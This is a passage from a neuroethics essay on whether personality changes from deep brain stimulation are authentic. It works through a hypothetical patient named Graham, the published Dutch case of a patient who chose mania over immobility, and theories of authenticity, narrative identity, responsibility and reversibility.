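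Nyholm and O'Neill also hold that a person's values determine which features belong to their true self. The test would then be whether the trait fits the patient's present values. If Graham now admires daring and thinks his old caution was timid, his daring passes the test, and neither his wife's thirty years with him nor his sister's memories can count against it.

Pugh and colleagues object that this leaves nothing to check the present values against. If the stimulation has changed what Graham admires as well as how he behaves, he will approve of his new behaviour, and a test confined to one moment can't detect the change.

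In their reply, *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections* (2017), Nyholm and O'Neill agree that the true self is partly something we find and partly something we make. Drawing on Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, they argue that patients can benefit from believing they have some freedom to choose which aspects of themselves represent who they really are. Graham may benefit in this way, but a belief can be good for a patient without being correct, and his wife complains that he is mistaken.

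### Values that support one another over time

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the conflict between self-discovery and self-creation is exaggerated. People's talents and dispositions suit them better to some lives than to others, and we can admit this without believing in a fixed essence. People can also remake themselves, though such change is difficult and "always only partial".

Pugh and colleagues build on this middle position and on Laura Waddell Ekstrom's theory of autonomy. On their account, a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs she holds that cohere, or are roughly compatible with one another. When two of her desires conflict, she has to decide which is more worth satisfying given everything else she values, and the resulting preference can become part of this set. Ekstrom gives three reasons for identifying the true self with these values and beliefs.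 They last because reasons support them, the person can defend them if challenged, and she feels comfortable owning them.

A change in this set is authentic if it makes sense to the person in terms of values that she keeps throughout the change. Pugh and colleagues compare this to Neurath's raft, which sailors must repair at sea, replacing some planks while they stand on the others. They might eventually replace every plank, but not all at once. On this reading, Scrooge really was a miser. The ghosts could change his mind by showing him that his miserliness was leading him to die alone and despised, which he already dreaded.

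To apply the test, the clinician would have to ask Graham for his reasons and compare them with what he valued before. Suppose he has always loved the sea and has long seen his timidity as a weakness that kept him from enjoying it. The sailing course then fits his old values. But suppose he has also always believed that a husband shouldn't gamble with his wife's security. If he still believes this, investing in the restaurant conflicts with the rest of his values. If he has stopped believing it, and can say only that it no longer bothers him, then he has lost a value that none of his other values gave him a reason to drop. On the coherence account, the same stimulation can therefore produce both authentic and inauthentic changes.

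This is also how Pugh and colleagues answer Erler and Hope. Graham's endorsement doesn't have to prove its own authenticity, because the clinician can ask whether it is part of a coherent character whose development the clinician can trace through a series of intelligible changes. The account doesn't require a basic self, just as some theories of knowledge don't require basic beliefs because they hold that our beliefs justify one another.

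A change that a patient deliberately sought through treatment can also pass the test. A patient who has DBS because she wants her values to change can understand the result in terms of that earlier wish, even if she can't make sense of the electrical mechanism. This reasoning doesn't apply to Graham, who consented to treatment for a tremor.

The hardest case for the theory is a person with two sets of values, each coherent, that conflict with each other. She has to decide which set to live by, but any value she could use to decide belongs to one of them. Pugh and colleagues concede that they have no easy answer, though they suggest that other people could help by drawing her attention to what is at stake. They add that believers in an essential self are hardly better off, since they still have to find out which of the two selves is the real one.

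Hindsight is another difficulty, because Graham can search sixty years of remarks and half-forgotten ambitions for anything that favours what he now feels like doing. More articulate patients will do this more convincingly. Clinicians could reduce the problem by recording before surgery what patients value, much as the Cleveland researchers recorded the characteristics their patients most feared losing.

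The tests give the most varied results for Graham's decision about the restaurant. The decision is his own on Frankfurt's test if he has no reservations, and on Nyholm and O'Neill's if he now values daring above security. On DeGrazia's test, it depends on how he reacts to learning about the setting. On the coherence test the decision probably isn't his, and on the self-discovery test it depends on whether one believes his wife or his sister. The coherence test looks the most useful in a clinic because it relies on evidence from before the operation, which the current can't have altered. But it takes long conversations, and it will be unfair to anyone who has had a sudden and genuine change of heart.

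The verdict also affects how much Graham's wish to keep the setting should count, because he may be judging the stimulation by values that it gave him. Pugh and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes apathetic from stimulation and is happy to continue because he doesn't care about the apathy. His doctors can learn much less from his preference than they normally could. Graham may be content for a similar reason, since a man who has lost some of his fear may also be less troubled by having lost it.

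### Why relatives and clinicians may see a different true self

Graham's wife says that the man who invested in the restaurant isn't her husband. Psychological experiments published in 2014 by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe give a reason to treat such remarks with care. Participants judged whether changes or actions reflected someone's true self, and were more likely to say so when they considered the behaviour morally good. Their own moral values affected their judgments, so liberals and conservatives could read about the same person and disagree about which behaviour reflected the true self. Whether the person was acting on a belief or a feeling made little difference.

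If relatives judge in the same way, "that isn't him" may partly mean "I don't like what he is doing". Graham's wife, who thinks it wrong to risk their savings, attributes his behavior to the stimulation, while his sister, who admires nerve, thinks he is himself again. A neurologist who considers prudence part of good health may likewise readily accept a patient's new cheerfulness as his real self returning but treat his new recklessness as a side effect. Pugh and colleagues cite research that found the same tendency when people judge themselves, so Graham's statement that he is finally himself may express little more than approval.

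The participants judged people from short written descriptions, so the experiments can't show how strong the bias is in someone married to the patient for thirty years. They also don't settle what the true self is. Pugh and colleagues point out that someone's true self could be bad even if people are reluctant to think so. And relatives sometimes notice impulsiveness that a patient has missed. A sensible clinician would therefore ask Graham's wife what he has done, how often, and what he was like before, and keep her answers separate from her opinion about who he really is. The clinician could also ask whether his wife would call a change she liked, such as his new willingness to fly, equally unlike him.

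Nyholm and O'Neill give more weight to other people's values. They suggest that when a patient's values swing between two states of mind, the state with values most people recognise as reasonable is more likely to express the true self. Pugh and colleagues reply, following John Stuart Mill, that the point of authenticity is for people to live in their own way and not merely copy the customs around them. If doctors identify a patient's real wishes by comparing them with popular ones, they may override her for her own good while claiming to respect her autonomy.

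Nyholm and O'Neill's reply, written with an anorexia patient in mind, gives the family a larger role. They argue that a state of mind in which the patient and her family can more easily share values can plausibly count as closer to her true self, if this helps their relationship, and that the family should let her work out what the shared values mean to her. This is humane advice for a family, but as a test of authenticity it would make Graham's true self depend partly on whom he married. Pugh describes the general risk that, if other people have much authority over what a patient's true values are, a dispute about authenticity may turn out to be only a dispute about what is good.

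### Doing without authenticity

Some writers conclude that clinicians don't need to determine which desires and values are a person's own. Matthis Synofzik and Thomas Schlaepfer argue that the usual principles of medical ethics are enough, namely that doctors should benefit patients, avoid harming them and respect their autonomy. James Hughes judges medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder by whether it makes the person "happier and more able to accomplish life goals".

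This would help Graham's neurologist a great deal, without anyone having to decide which Graham is real. She could check that he has the capacity to decide about his treatment, ask whether his life is going better, and point out the danger to his wife's security. She might also propose a slightly lower current or suggest requiring both spouses' signatures for large withdrawals.

But Hughes's test depends on life goals, and Graham's goals may have changed too. If the stimulation gave him the ambition to own part of a restaurant, it isn't obvious that achieving it would benefit him the way achieving an old ambition would. Pugh and colleagues raise this doubt about goals that don't express a person's own character. Autonomy doesn't fully replace authenticity either, because on some accounts a decision is autonomous only if it reflects the person's authentic values. On less demanding accounts,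 Graham's decision is autonomous if he understands the facts and reasons from his current values, and his neurologist then has no grounds for giving a preference less weight because the stimulation produced it.

Patients would also lose some protection if doctors ignored authenticity. *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* defends authenticity partly as a way to stop others from restricting or overriding a person's choices, especially high-stakes ones, merely because they disagree. When an adult refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, most doctors think she is acting against her interests, but they accept the refusal if it genuinely expresses her core values. A doctor who considered only her well-being would give her the blood. Assessing only her capacity to make decisions would protect her refusal, but it would not distinguish a lifelong conviction from one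 that appeared last week with a new stimulator setting.

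## Identity as a life story shared with other people

A person can usually explain how she came to hold a lifelong conviction, but she may have no such explanation for one that arrived last week with a new stimulator setting. Marya Schechtman, who posed the characterization question, bases her account of identity on explanations of this kind. In her view, called narrative self-constitution, people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as continuing stories, and a trait or action belongs to someone because it has a place in her story. This doesn't require her to write an autobiography or think about her whole life at once. Graham is telling part of his story when he says that he became careful with money after watching his father go bankrupt.

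De Haan and colleagues quote two constraints that Schechtman sets on the life stories that can constitute a person's identity. Under the articulation constraint, a person must be able to give the basic facts of her life and explain how they fit together, including why she has acted as she has. Under the reality constraint, her story must fit basic observable facts about the world. She can still meet this constraint if she gets the year of her wedding wrong, but not if she says she is dead.

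### When the story has a gap

Graham can explain his old caution, but his investment in the restaurant is harder to explain. If he says that the clinic changed a setting and he stopped worrying, he fails the articulation constraint, because he names a cause without showing how the investment followed from his beliefs or plans. If he insists that he had been moving toward the decision for years and that the stimulator played no part, he fails the reality constraint. According to Goddard's *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the “Lens of Agency”*, Schechtman uses this dilemma to argue that DBS can threaten identity. Schechtman's own invented patient, Mr Garrison, changes even more than Graham does. After DBS for his Parkinson's symptoms, he turns from a shy, loyal Republican into an outgoing Democrat who has left his job to promote political and charitable causes.

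Successful treatment can also open a gap. *Losing Meaning* explains that people use their stories to organise their lives and give events personal significance. A patient facing the burden of normality after a long illness may therefore know what has happened to her but not what to do next. In *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Boulicault, Goering and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people who had DBS for depression or OCD and, separately, a relative of each. One woman was so pleased with the treatment that she choked up describing it, yet she had struggled for a long time with "how to restart your life all over again".

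Schechtman thinks patients can often mend such gaps. After a sudden change, it may help a patient to take a longer view. She chose to have DBS, so she can see the strange weeks after surgery as one episode in a life she is still directing. Schechtman suggests that patients and relatives prepare for lasting changes by working out before the operation how their lives might continue afterwards. Graham and his wife, for example, could have discussed what they would do if he became more impulsive, and who would look after the savings.

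Consent best connects a patient's life before and after treatment when the patient wanted the change, as with a woman who has DBS for depression and becomes cheerful. Graham's consent explains why he has electrodes in his brain, but not why he no longer minds risking his wife's money.

De Haan and colleagues object that a patient who wants to avoid deceiving himself needs more than a convincing story. Many stories fit the basic facts, including "this is a side effect" and "this is who I actually am", and Schechtman's theory gives no way to choose between them. They also have Schechtman in mind when they warn against mistaking a side effect for a problem of adjustment. Graham's neurologist should consider lowering the current before anyone helps Graham make his recklessness part of his life story.

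### False, misdirected or trivially true

The philosopher Françoise Baylis agrees that identity is a story but denies that anyone writes it alone. In her relational account, a person presents a version of who she is, other people accept or resist it, and she keeps or revises it in response. Her identity is the version that reaches what Baylis calls equilibrium, a temporary balance between how she sees herself and how others see her. Graham might reach equilibrium at the sailing club, where nobody knew him before and everyone thinks he is daring, but not at home.

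Baylis argues that the claim that DBS threatens identity is false, misdirected or trivially true, depending on what one means by it.

She calls it false because identity changes throughout life. Graham's life has no script, so the stimulator can't have made him depart from one. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the cautious Graham was the permanent one. But as de Haan and colleagues point out, people can care about authenticity without believing in a static self. And a process with no fixed outcome can still go wrong, as an unscripted conversation does when one speaker drowns out the other. Baylis accepts something close to this when she discusses patients who gamble compulsively after DBS. She agrees that DBS threatens identity if it damages a person's agency (their ability to make informed and rational choices) so badly that they can no longer contribute to their own story.

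She calls the claim misdirected because she thinks the real threat comes from other people's prejudice against disabled people. Carr (2022), in *Paradoxical Neuroethical Crisis of Agency and Identity*, describes a patient who fits her view well, a man in his sixties who had lived with DBS for OCD for 15 years and reported minimal side effects. He was still distressed about his agency and identity, which Carr traces to his spouse, who blamed him for needing the device.

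One such case shows that other people can do this kind of harm, but the stimulation can do it too. Some Parkinson's patients with psychiatric symptoms after DBS improved when clinicians adjusted the stimulation, without anyone's attitudes having to change. The two causes can also work together. The German academic Helmut Dubiel, who had DBS for Parkinson's disease, wrote in his memoir that he had to choose between walking and talking. When the current was high enough for him to walk any distance, people couldn't hear him, and when it was low enough for him to speak clearly, he could hardly move and became depressed. He felt that his weak voice set him apart from his peers. Kinder listeners would have helped, but the stimulation contributed to the weak voice they were reacting to.

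The charge of triviality is harder to answer. If DBS threatens identity because the patient's story would have gone differently without it, then so do graduation, marriage and the birth of a child. Pugh explains that a theory can answer the charge by separating the changes that matter from those that don't, based on either what changed or how the change came about. Schechtman looks at how it came about. A man who marries can usually say why he did, and his later life follows partly from his reasons, but Graham's new attitude to risk began with a stimulator setting.

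This answer works, and it means the claim that DBS threatens identity is no longer trivial. But the same claim applies to a stroke, a dopamine drug or Parkinson's disease itself, which can also change what someone wants without giving them a reason for the change. Baylis is right that people use "threat to identity" to mean too many different things. Her exception for damaged agency is more useful to a clinician than her three objections.

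### How other people support or block a new self-understanding

Goddard develops that exception. She draws on Catriona Mackenzie and Mary Walker, who treat autonomy as a set of skills, such as judging one's own conduct and deciding what to do, that people learn and use among others. People also need enough self-trust and self-respect to take their own judgment seriously. On this view, Graham's neurologist would ask which of these skills the stimulation has weakened and which it has restored, rather than whether he is still himself. He may, for example, be better at making up his mind but worse at reconsidering. Goddard's approach is also embodied, meaning it holds that people experience themselves through their bodies and through how others respond to them.

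Goddard argues that Schechtman conflates identity with autonomy. A person can govern herself well even if parts of her life story conflict, and having an intelligible story does not guarantee that she governs herself well. Separating the two also gives patients another way to repair a gap in their stories, because they can include an episode without endorsing what they did in it. Daniel, who gambled after DBS and hated it, could speak of "the month the stimulator had me betting". He would be acknowledging that it happened to him but denying that it expressed what he cared about.

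He would find this harder to say if his family kept calling him a gambler. Mackenzie and Walker write that people's ability to rebuild their stories depends partly on whether others give them the recognition they need. Boulicault and colleagues found that some relatives gave this recognition. Before one man had noticed any improvement, his wife and daughter told him that he was smiling more and seemed to be enjoying himself. He found their remarks "kind of healing", and said they had been right but it "hadn't caught up to me yet".

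The woman who struggled to restart her life had a more mixed experience. When she was irritable, her husband would ask whether her devices were off and make her check. He found this slightly funny, but it felt like an attack to her, and she couldn't ask him the same because he had no device. When her son was born, seven years after treatment began, her mother came to stay while her husband was away, and the woman felt her family still didn't trust her to cope. They had accepted that DBS worked but didn't fully accept her as a well person. Yet she thought her husband was right about three-quarters of the time when he noticed a problem.

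More basically, Graham and his wife disagree about whether he has changed for the better. When he books a flight or argues with the bank, she says it's the stimulator. If she says this every time, he can't present any decision to her as his own, however well he explains it. His sister and the sailing club treat the same decisions as his, so he spends more time with them and becomes more certain that he is right, though their acceptance doesn't make him right. His wife's resistance may protect him if the stimulation has impaired his judgment, but otherwise it may confine him to the role of a patient. Baylis and Goddard can explain why her opinion affects him so much, but someone has to examine how he makes decisions to find out whether she is correct.

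Relational agency is the idea that people act with support from others and are still the ones acting. Sara Goering and colleagues apply this idea to DBS and consider whether a device could support someone's agency much as other people do. They are particularly concerned with closed-loop devices, which adjust the stimulation automatically. A woman whose device calms her before she knows she is upset may not be able to tell how much of her calm is her own doing. *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies*, a commentary on their paper, calls for greater clarity about what agency and identity mean here. This is a reasonable request, since people can't argue with stimulation the way they can with a friend's advice.

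### Whether the debate itself harms patients

Sabine Müller, Merlin Bittlinger and Henrik Walter argue that the debate about identity threatens neurosurgical patients. They worry mainly about advance directives, in which people state how they want doctors to treat them if they lose capacity. If a theory implies that the patient is not the person who signed the directive, doctors might set it aside, and she would lose control over her care. They also complain that philosophers rely on contested metaphysics, which they think has no place in the law of a liberal society, and on vague and contradictory remarks from patients and families. They would prefer more research on personality change, full information about its risks, and wider use of directives.

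Nyholm (2017), in *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?*, replies that those who call the debate a threat have generalised from a few theories to all of them. He accepts that some writers have argued from numerical identity against following certain directives. But Schechtman and Baylis are concerned with how people interpret themselves and one another, and he doubts that anyone could use most such theories to argue for or against directives. He adds that philosophers discuss patients' remarks to understand their worries, not to prove a metaphysical theory, and that dismissing the remarks as vague would be worse than discussing them. Doctors also need some idea of what patients fear about personality change before they can explain the risk.

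Nyholm concedes that some philosophers have perhaps focused on too narrow a range of outcomes, without considering them alongside the full range, which includes many very good ones. *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation* (2020) makes a related criticism. According to Pugh, it argues that ethicists wrongly treat extreme cases, such as mania, as stronger versions of what typical patients experience, when the two raise different kinds of concern.

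Pugh also finds the argument about directives circular. Müller and her colleagues defend directives partly on the grounds that they benefit patients. But on a psychological theory of identity, a patient who has lost continuity with the signer is a different person, and a directive to withhold life-saving treatment might harm her. The claim that the directive benefits her therefore assumes that the theory is false.

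Nyholm's reply answers the charge about directives against Schechtman and Baylis, since a single life story needs one individual who lives through it. But their theories could do harm in another way. A neurologist impressed by Schechtman's dilemma might tell Graham that his love of sailing isn't really his. On Baylis's own account, a remark like that from someone with authority could make it harder for Graham to work out who he now is.

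### Using a life story in the clinic

Jecker and Ko, in *Is That the Same Person?*, recommend a narrative approach to neurosurgery cases because it fits what matters to patients in ordinary life and allows identity to persist by degrees. This is an advantage when a patient feels partly changed. But a neurologist who sees Graham briefly to adjust his stimulator hears very little of his story. A record of his values from before surgery would help, but she will still depend heavily on his relatives to learn what happens between appointments.

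Relatives can be good witnesses, but they often have something to lose. Graham's wife has her savings at stake. Other spouses may miss being needed, or overlook a problem because they badly want the treatment to have worked. The husband who asked about the devices admitted to "a nasty habit of translating" for his wife at clinic visits, which led the doctors to talk more to him than to her. A clinician can guard against this by seeing the patient and relative separately for part of the visit, as Boulicault and colleagues did so that each could speak freely.

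A relative's report should count most when it includes a date and concerns something the patient is badly placed to notice, such as talking faster or sleeping less, and much less when it is a verdict on who the patient really is. Patients differ on how far to rely on their families. Three patients in Boulicault's study thought they were the best judges of whether their settings needed adjusting, while another thought his family was more objective. All seven patients had a close relative willing to take part, so the study can't show how well relying on relatives works in families that have fallen out.

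Even an honest patient and a fair-minded relative can agree on a story that leaves out the cause of a change. Suppose nobody had noticed that Graham's boldness began with a new setting. He might have said that turning sixty had taught him not to waste time, and his wife might have believed him. Schechtman's constraints and Baylis's equilibrium would have given them no reason to doubt this story, because it explained his behaviour, fit every fact they knew and was accepted by his wife. The clinician should therefore compare the date of a change with the records of settings and drug doses before she asks the patient what the change means to him. Those records may be incomplete. When the husband in Boulicault's study wanted to know when his wife's device had switched off, so that he could learn from her bad days, staff told him that the device didn't keep the data.

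## The Dutch patient who chose stimulation and mania

Graham's neurologist can look for a setting that keeps his hands steady and brings back some of his caution. A Dutch team could find no such compromise for one of their patients. Ethicists have argued about that patient's decision since the team published *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004).

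### What the doctors reported

The 62-year-old man had advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he began stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, he was in a manic state that his doctors attributed to the treatment. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost decision-making capacity. A mood stabiliser did not help. When the doctors changed the stimulator settings, his mood returned to normal and he recovered his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

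The doctors found no setting between these two states. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move acceptably and manage everyday tasks. After a thorough ethical evaluation, they let him decide while the stimulation was off, because they judged that he had capacity in that state. He chose stimulation and entered the psychiatric ward under a legal commitment, as he wished.

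The patient wanted to be committed, and the hospital probably needed that legal authority to carry out what he had asked for. Once he was manic again, he would lack the capacity to agree to stay, and he might try to leave.

### What later accounts added

Albert Leentjens, the psychiatrist who led the 2004 report, returned to the case with the ethicists Horstkötter and de Wert in a 2017 Dutch article on psychiatric DBS, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*. They write that as the disease progressed, the range of current that let the patient move well and keep his judgement gradually narrowed until it disappeared. They call his stimulated state disinhibition, whereas the 2004 report calls it mania. The two accounts are compatible, but a reader of the later one might imagine a milder condition, in which the patient could perhaps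 still make some decisions for himself.

The same two ethicists, Horstkötter and de Wert, give more details in *Ethical Considerations* (2020), published in a textbook that Leentjens co-edited. They had worked with Leentjens, so they were well placed to know. They report that the man had first entered a psychiatric ward involuntarily, and that his behaviour had caused family trouble and debts. They also report that his doctors arranged to turn the stimulation off periodically so that he could regain capacity and review his choice, which makes the decision much easier to defend.

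Some retellings make the choice sound more final than the evidence warrants. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, write that the patient decided "to spend his life at the psychiatric hospital". The abstract of the 2004 report records which option he chose, but not that he chose it for life. Meier and D'Sa's main argument, that doctors shouldn't assume a patient decides best with the stimulator on, doesn't depend on this detail. This patient could decide only with it off, even though his symptoms were then severe.

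The abstract doesn't give his reasons or quote him, which is a larger gap. Most of the philosophical readings supply a reason for him.

One case is enough to show that a person's capacity can depend on a stimulator setting, and that someone whom doctors judge to have capacity can prefer mania to immobility, but not how many patients face such a choice or what most of them would choose. Horstkötter and de Wert write that such psychiatric side effects have become far less common as surgeons have learned more about the anatomy of the targets. A clinician today might also try steering the current with a segmented lead before concluding that no middle setting exists. The direction of the effect may differ in other illnesses. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (2017) found no empirical studies devoted to DBS and autonomy, but hypothesizes that people with major depression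 are more likely to gain autonomy from the treatment than to lose it, because depression itself undermines autonomy so much.

### Suffering, authenticity and autonomy

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, the philosopher Walter Glannon (2009) argues that the patient was choosing between two states of mind, the suffering of a man who can't move and the disturbance of a man who is manic, although he may seem at first to have traded his mind for the use of his body. The patient judged the mania to be the lesser evil. Other people would choose differently. Freud, who had a painful oral cancer for years, refused anything stronger than aspirin until the end because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly.

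Glannon also uses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between experiential interests, which concern how life feels, and critical interests, which concern a person's wider values and commitments. Glannon thinks the patient's experiential interest in relief outweighed his critical interests. He may be wrong, because the patient may always have thought it shameful to depend on others to wash and feed him. In that case, being able to move was also a critical interest, and his choice reflected his values as much as his suffering.

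Felicitas Kraemer suggests a different motive. In *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011), she treats authenticity as a felt state, which a person reveals by saying things like "I feel like myself", and alienation as its opposite. She discusses Parkinson's patients who felt authentic only under stimulation and looked back on their lives without it as alienated, and others for whom the reverse was true. In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), she applies this to the Dutch patient. Perhaps he felt authentic when stimulated and alienated without it. If so, he faced a conflict between authenticity and autonomy, by which she means mental competence, because he could have only one at a time.

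Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this is speculation, because Kraemer relies on her own interpretation and not on anything the patient said. (Richter also writes that Kraemer's conclusions rest solely on one patient's testimony, which is hard to reconcile with this objection.) Kraemer presented her reading only as a possibility. But by her own definition, we learn whether someone feels authentic mainly from what he says, so the missing testimony is a serious problem for her. It is also a problem for Glannon, who states as fact that the man chose on quality-of-life grounds. This is also a guess, though a more likely one, since wanting to get out of bed needs no special explanation.

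*Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), a reply to Kraemer in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, accepts her reading for the sake of argument but rejects her conclusion. It argues that competence and authenticity are both necessary for autonomy, so they can't be rival principles. If a patient has one without the other, this shows that competence alone is a poor guide to whether he is governing his own life. The reply draws on relational theories of autonomy, which hold that doctors should do more than avoid interfering with the patient.

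If Kraemer is right about how the man felt, then according to the reply, neither state gave him everything that autonomy requires. He could reason while bedridden without stimulation, but he felt like himself only when stimulation made him manic, and then he could not reason well enough to decide. His doctors could not settle the matter just by confirming that he had capacity and recording his answer. They would have had to talk with him, and perhaps with his family, about what moving again meant to him and what harm the mania had done.

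Even so, he could have made an authentic decision in an inauthentic state. A man can feel estranged from a body that won't move and still decide, by values he has held all his life, that he wants to escape from it. The Dutch patient also chose stimulation when it was not affecting his judgement, unlike Graham, whose wish to stay bold may itself be an effect of the current.

### Choosing to lose the capacity to choose

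Glannon finds the case paradoxical because the patient's autonomous decision took away his autonomy, including his capacity to decide later whether to continue. Yet people validly agree to lose capacity whenever they accept a general anaesthetic. This case is unusual because the loss had no fixed end and the patient would be awake throughout, with wishes that his doctors could not treat as decisions.

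Glannon compares the choice to an advance directive but notes some differences. A person with early Alzheimer's disease writes a directive for a slow, irreversible decline, whereas this man lost capacity as soon as he got the stimulation he had asked for, and his doctors could reverse the loss. He also didn't want the mania, but accepted it as a side effect of the stimulation that let him move.

The reversibility also helps with a problem about consent. The philosopher Laurie Paul calls an experience transformative if it is radically new to someone and changes them fundamentally. People may not be able to judge beforehand what such an experience will be like. Pugh's *No going back?* (2019) uses the Dutch patient as an example and stresses that he had the capacity to make the decision because the mania was reversible. He had also already lived in both states. If surgeons had destroyed the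 tissue instead of stimulating it, and this had left him permanently manic, he could never have returned to his earlier state to compare the two.

Glannon argues that the doctors must later offer to stop the stimulation, so that the patient can reconsider his choice while he has the capacity to decide. But he adds that if the patient competently refuses these reviews, the doctors must respect that too. This goes too far. Without the reviews, the choice is irrevocable in practice, because the patient might change his mind and have no way to act on it. The reviews are unpleasant because he will be helpless while they last, which is a good reason to keep them brief and infrequent but a weak reason to abandon them.

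The manic man might also ask for the stimulation to be switched off before a review is due. Before refusing on the grounds that he lacks capacity and that they are following the wishes he expressed when competent, his doctors should check whether he can make this particular decision. Even if he can't, they can find out what he wants by switching the stimulation off and asking him whether he meant it. If he did, his earlier choice no longer binds anyone. If he asks to have it back on, they have lost little by checking. They would learn less from granting a request to stay on, because he would remain in the state where his judgement is in doubt.

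The decision would be harder if he asked to be switched off whenever he was manic and switched on whenever he was clear-headed. Following his clear-headed requests would then mean treating him while he protested, much as under a self-binding directive, in which a person asks in advance to be treated even if they later refuse. Each protest would weaken the case for doing so, especially if he seemed distressed and not merely contrary. He presumably chose stimulation because he expected it to make his life better.

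Despair raises the opposite worry, that the clear-headed man was less free than he looked. Glannon replies that neither desperation nor mild depression is enough to remove capacity, and he sees no obvious emotional impairment in this patient, whose mood the 2004 report describes as normal. It can be rational to be desperate to escape something terrible. But despair could still have distorted his reasoning. If he couldn't believe that skilled nursing would make any difference to his life in bed, or couldn't take seriously that he might wreck his finances again, he would have failed to appreciate facts that mattered to his choice. The doctors could check for this by asking him to describe an ordinary day in each place, and by repeating the question on other days. They couldn't keep doing this indefinitely, because he had to lie immobile while they waited.

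Respecting the man's choice was also demanding for his doctors because, as Horstkötter and de Wert point out, doing good for him meant actively taking away his decision-making capacity. The team couldn't use a general ranking of health over illness to determine which option harmed him less, so they needed to know how he ranked the options himself.

### Who answers for what he does

The man had already run up debts under stimulation, and he might do worse in future. Philosophers who study such cases disagree about how far a person's responsibility depends on the history of the desires behind an act. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One’s Mental Life*, discusses a test from Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman. On their view, someone is fully responsible for acting on a trait only if:

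1. she is competent, which includes being capable of self-control and critical reflection;
2. she would not feel alienated from the trait if she reflected, without distortion, on how she came to have it.

The Dutch patient probably fails the first condition whenever he is manic. Daniel, who was ashamed of his gambling after DBS, fails the second. Graham may pass both, since he understands what he is doing and doesn't mind that the stimulator made him bold.

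De Marco thinks a person like Graham can pass the test too easily. In his counterexample, a neurosurgeon secretly makes a generous woman miserly and also weakens her dislike of having been altered this way. She can still reject her new miserliness but wouldn't, so she passes the test, although she hardly seems fully responsible for being miserly. To assess her control over the change, De Marco therefore also asks whether it bypassed her capacity to assess and revise her values. Bypassing doesn't excuse everything, because people pick up many ordinary attitudes without reflection. It matters most when the change is radical and happens without the person's knowledge or consent.

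On this view, the Dutch patient's responsibility differs before and after his choice. His first debts came from a mania he had not chosen. He had agreed to stimulation to help him move, and even if someone had warned him about mania, accepting a risk is much less than choosing the result. After he chose, he knew that stimulation would make him manic and roughly how he would behave. De Marco allows that arranging such a change for oneself may be enough to make a person responsible for some of the acts that follow. More spending would be a plausible example because he had done it before, while a sudden assault would be a weaker one if nothing in his earlier mania had pointed to violence.

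According to *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, legal responsibility typically requires both an act and the intention to commit it. A manic man who signs for a loan intends to sign, so he could be excused only if he lacked capacity, and the rules on capacity vary between countries and between debts and crimes. The same paper describes a possible "responsibility gap", in which people who use neurotechnology deserve less blame than they would without it. A 2014 column in the Dutch law journal *Verkeersrecht* describes a symposium in Amsterdam that year, which included a call for specific legislation on DBS. A neurosurgeon there was uneasy about psychiatric DBS partly because he had to rely heavily on a psychiatrist's guidance while remaining answerable for the outcome, including before a disciplinary tribunal.

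If the patient is less to blame, some of the responsibility may pass to the people who control the stimulator. The doctors in the Dutch case turned the current back up knowing what it did to him, so they owed protection to him and to anyone he might harm. The closed ward provided part of that protection. The best time to protect his money was before they restarted the stimulation, when he still had the capacity to give someone he trusted control of his accounts. He could not consent on behalf of the nurses and other patients, who would also have to live with his mania.

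## What switching the stimulator off can and cannot show

The Dutch doctors could ask their patient to choose while he was clear-headed only because they could switch his stimulation off. Doctors often call DBS reversible for this reason, and many think it ethically easier to offer than a lesion operation, in which surgeons destroy a small piece of brain tissue. The comparison matters most in psychiatry. When Pugh wrote *No going back?* in 2019, nobody had published a trial comparing DBS with lesions for a psychiatric disorder, so anyone who preferred DBS had to cite advantages other than better results in such a trial, and reversibility was a prominent one.

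### What goes away and what stays

When a clinician switches the device off, the current stops at once, but its effects can take up to a few hours to fade, depending on the patient and the position of the electrode.

Some effects may persist after the stimulator is switched off. Inserting the lead damages a little tissue and leaves a scar. Devan Stahl and colleagues rely partly on this damage when they argue that psychiatric DBS should face the same legal restrictions as lesion surgery. Diana Ruge and colleagues found that some patients with movement disorders kept the benefit after stimulation stopped, and suggested that more than four and a half years of current had reorganised their brains. An earlier study found no carry-over after six months. The philosopher Jennifer Mundale adds that there are too few long-term data to be sure what else might persist.

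Pugh replies that some permanent effects matter far more than others, as losing a limb matters more than a scar from minor surgery. He also thinks a benefit that becomes permanent only after years is no great worry, because the patient has had plenty of time to stop stimulation. That argument is convincing when the benefit is steadier hands, but less so when the change is in what someone cares about. A man like Graham, who enjoys the boldness that came with a new setting, would have had years to stop but wouldn't have wanted to.

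Pugh more usefully distinguishes two senses of "reversible". A cold is reversible in the weak sense that it goes away, but the patient can't choose when. The main effects of DBS are reversible in a stronger sense, which he calls "full-blooded", because someone can choose when to stop and restart them. In terms of well-being alone, this isn't wholly an advantage, because a lesion that works keeps working without batteries, clinic visits or the risks of maintaining an implant. Pugh thinks autonomy is the better argument for DBS, since a patient can find out what the treatment does to her and then decide whether to continue.

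Switching the stimulator off cannot undo what happened while it was on. If Graham's neurologist restored the old setting, he would still remember sailing, a third of the couple's savings would still be in the restaurant, and his wife might still not trust him.

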